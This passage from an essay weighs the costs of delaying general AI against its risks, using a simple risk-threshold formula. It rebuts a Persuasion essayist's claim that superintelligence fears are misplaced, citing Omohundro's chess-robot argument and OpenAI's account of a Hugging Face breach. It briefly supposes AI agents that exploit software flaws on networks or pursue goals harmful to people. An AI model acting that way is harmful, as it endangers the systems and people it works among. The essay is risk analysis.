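p < d/T

If the delay is 10 years, somebody who counts the next 50 years should accept a risk of up to 20 percent rather than wait, while somebody who counts the next 1,000 should accept no more than 1 percent. An elderly patient and a person concerned about future generations could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about waiting. The calculation assumes that the delay makes general AI safe, which favours Aguirre. If researchers learned little during those ten years, the patient would have lost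 a possible cure with little reduction in risk.

Narrow tools also reduce what is lost by waiting, as in Hassabis's plan, because *d* then includes only the benefits that these tools cannot supply. But nobody knows how large those benefits are. Some narrow skills may need broad training, as in Michaud's puzzle, and MAI-DxO achieved its medical results with the help of general models.

### Whether the fear is misplaced

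If superintelligence is not dangerous, there is little reason to give up anything to avoid it. An essayist in the online magazine Persuasion, replying to a call for an international ban, argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. AI might, for example, design vaccines against new viruses or help prevent famine, and a ban could block these uses. This is a fair objection to stopping AI in general, but it has less force against the proposals above, whose supporters want to keep specialised tools for such work.

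The essayist also attacks the idea of superintelligence, arguing that intelligence is a loose name for many different skills, so it makes no sense to say that a machine has more of it than people do. Drexler would agree with much of that. But the danger doesn't depend on intelligence being a single scale. An agent that is better than any defender at finding flaws in software is dangerous on a network, whatever it scores on other tests.

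The next argument is that self-improvement is not new, since programmers have used programs to write programs since the early days of computing, and that nearly all processes of improvement eventually level off. That is probably true, but the level could be very high. AlphaGo Zero must also have had a limit, and it far surpassed the best human players before reaching it.

Finally, the essayist rejects the idea that machines will develop goals of their own and turn against people. Some popular accounts describe the danger that way, but neither Omohundro's argument about the chess robot nor OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face breach depends on that idea.
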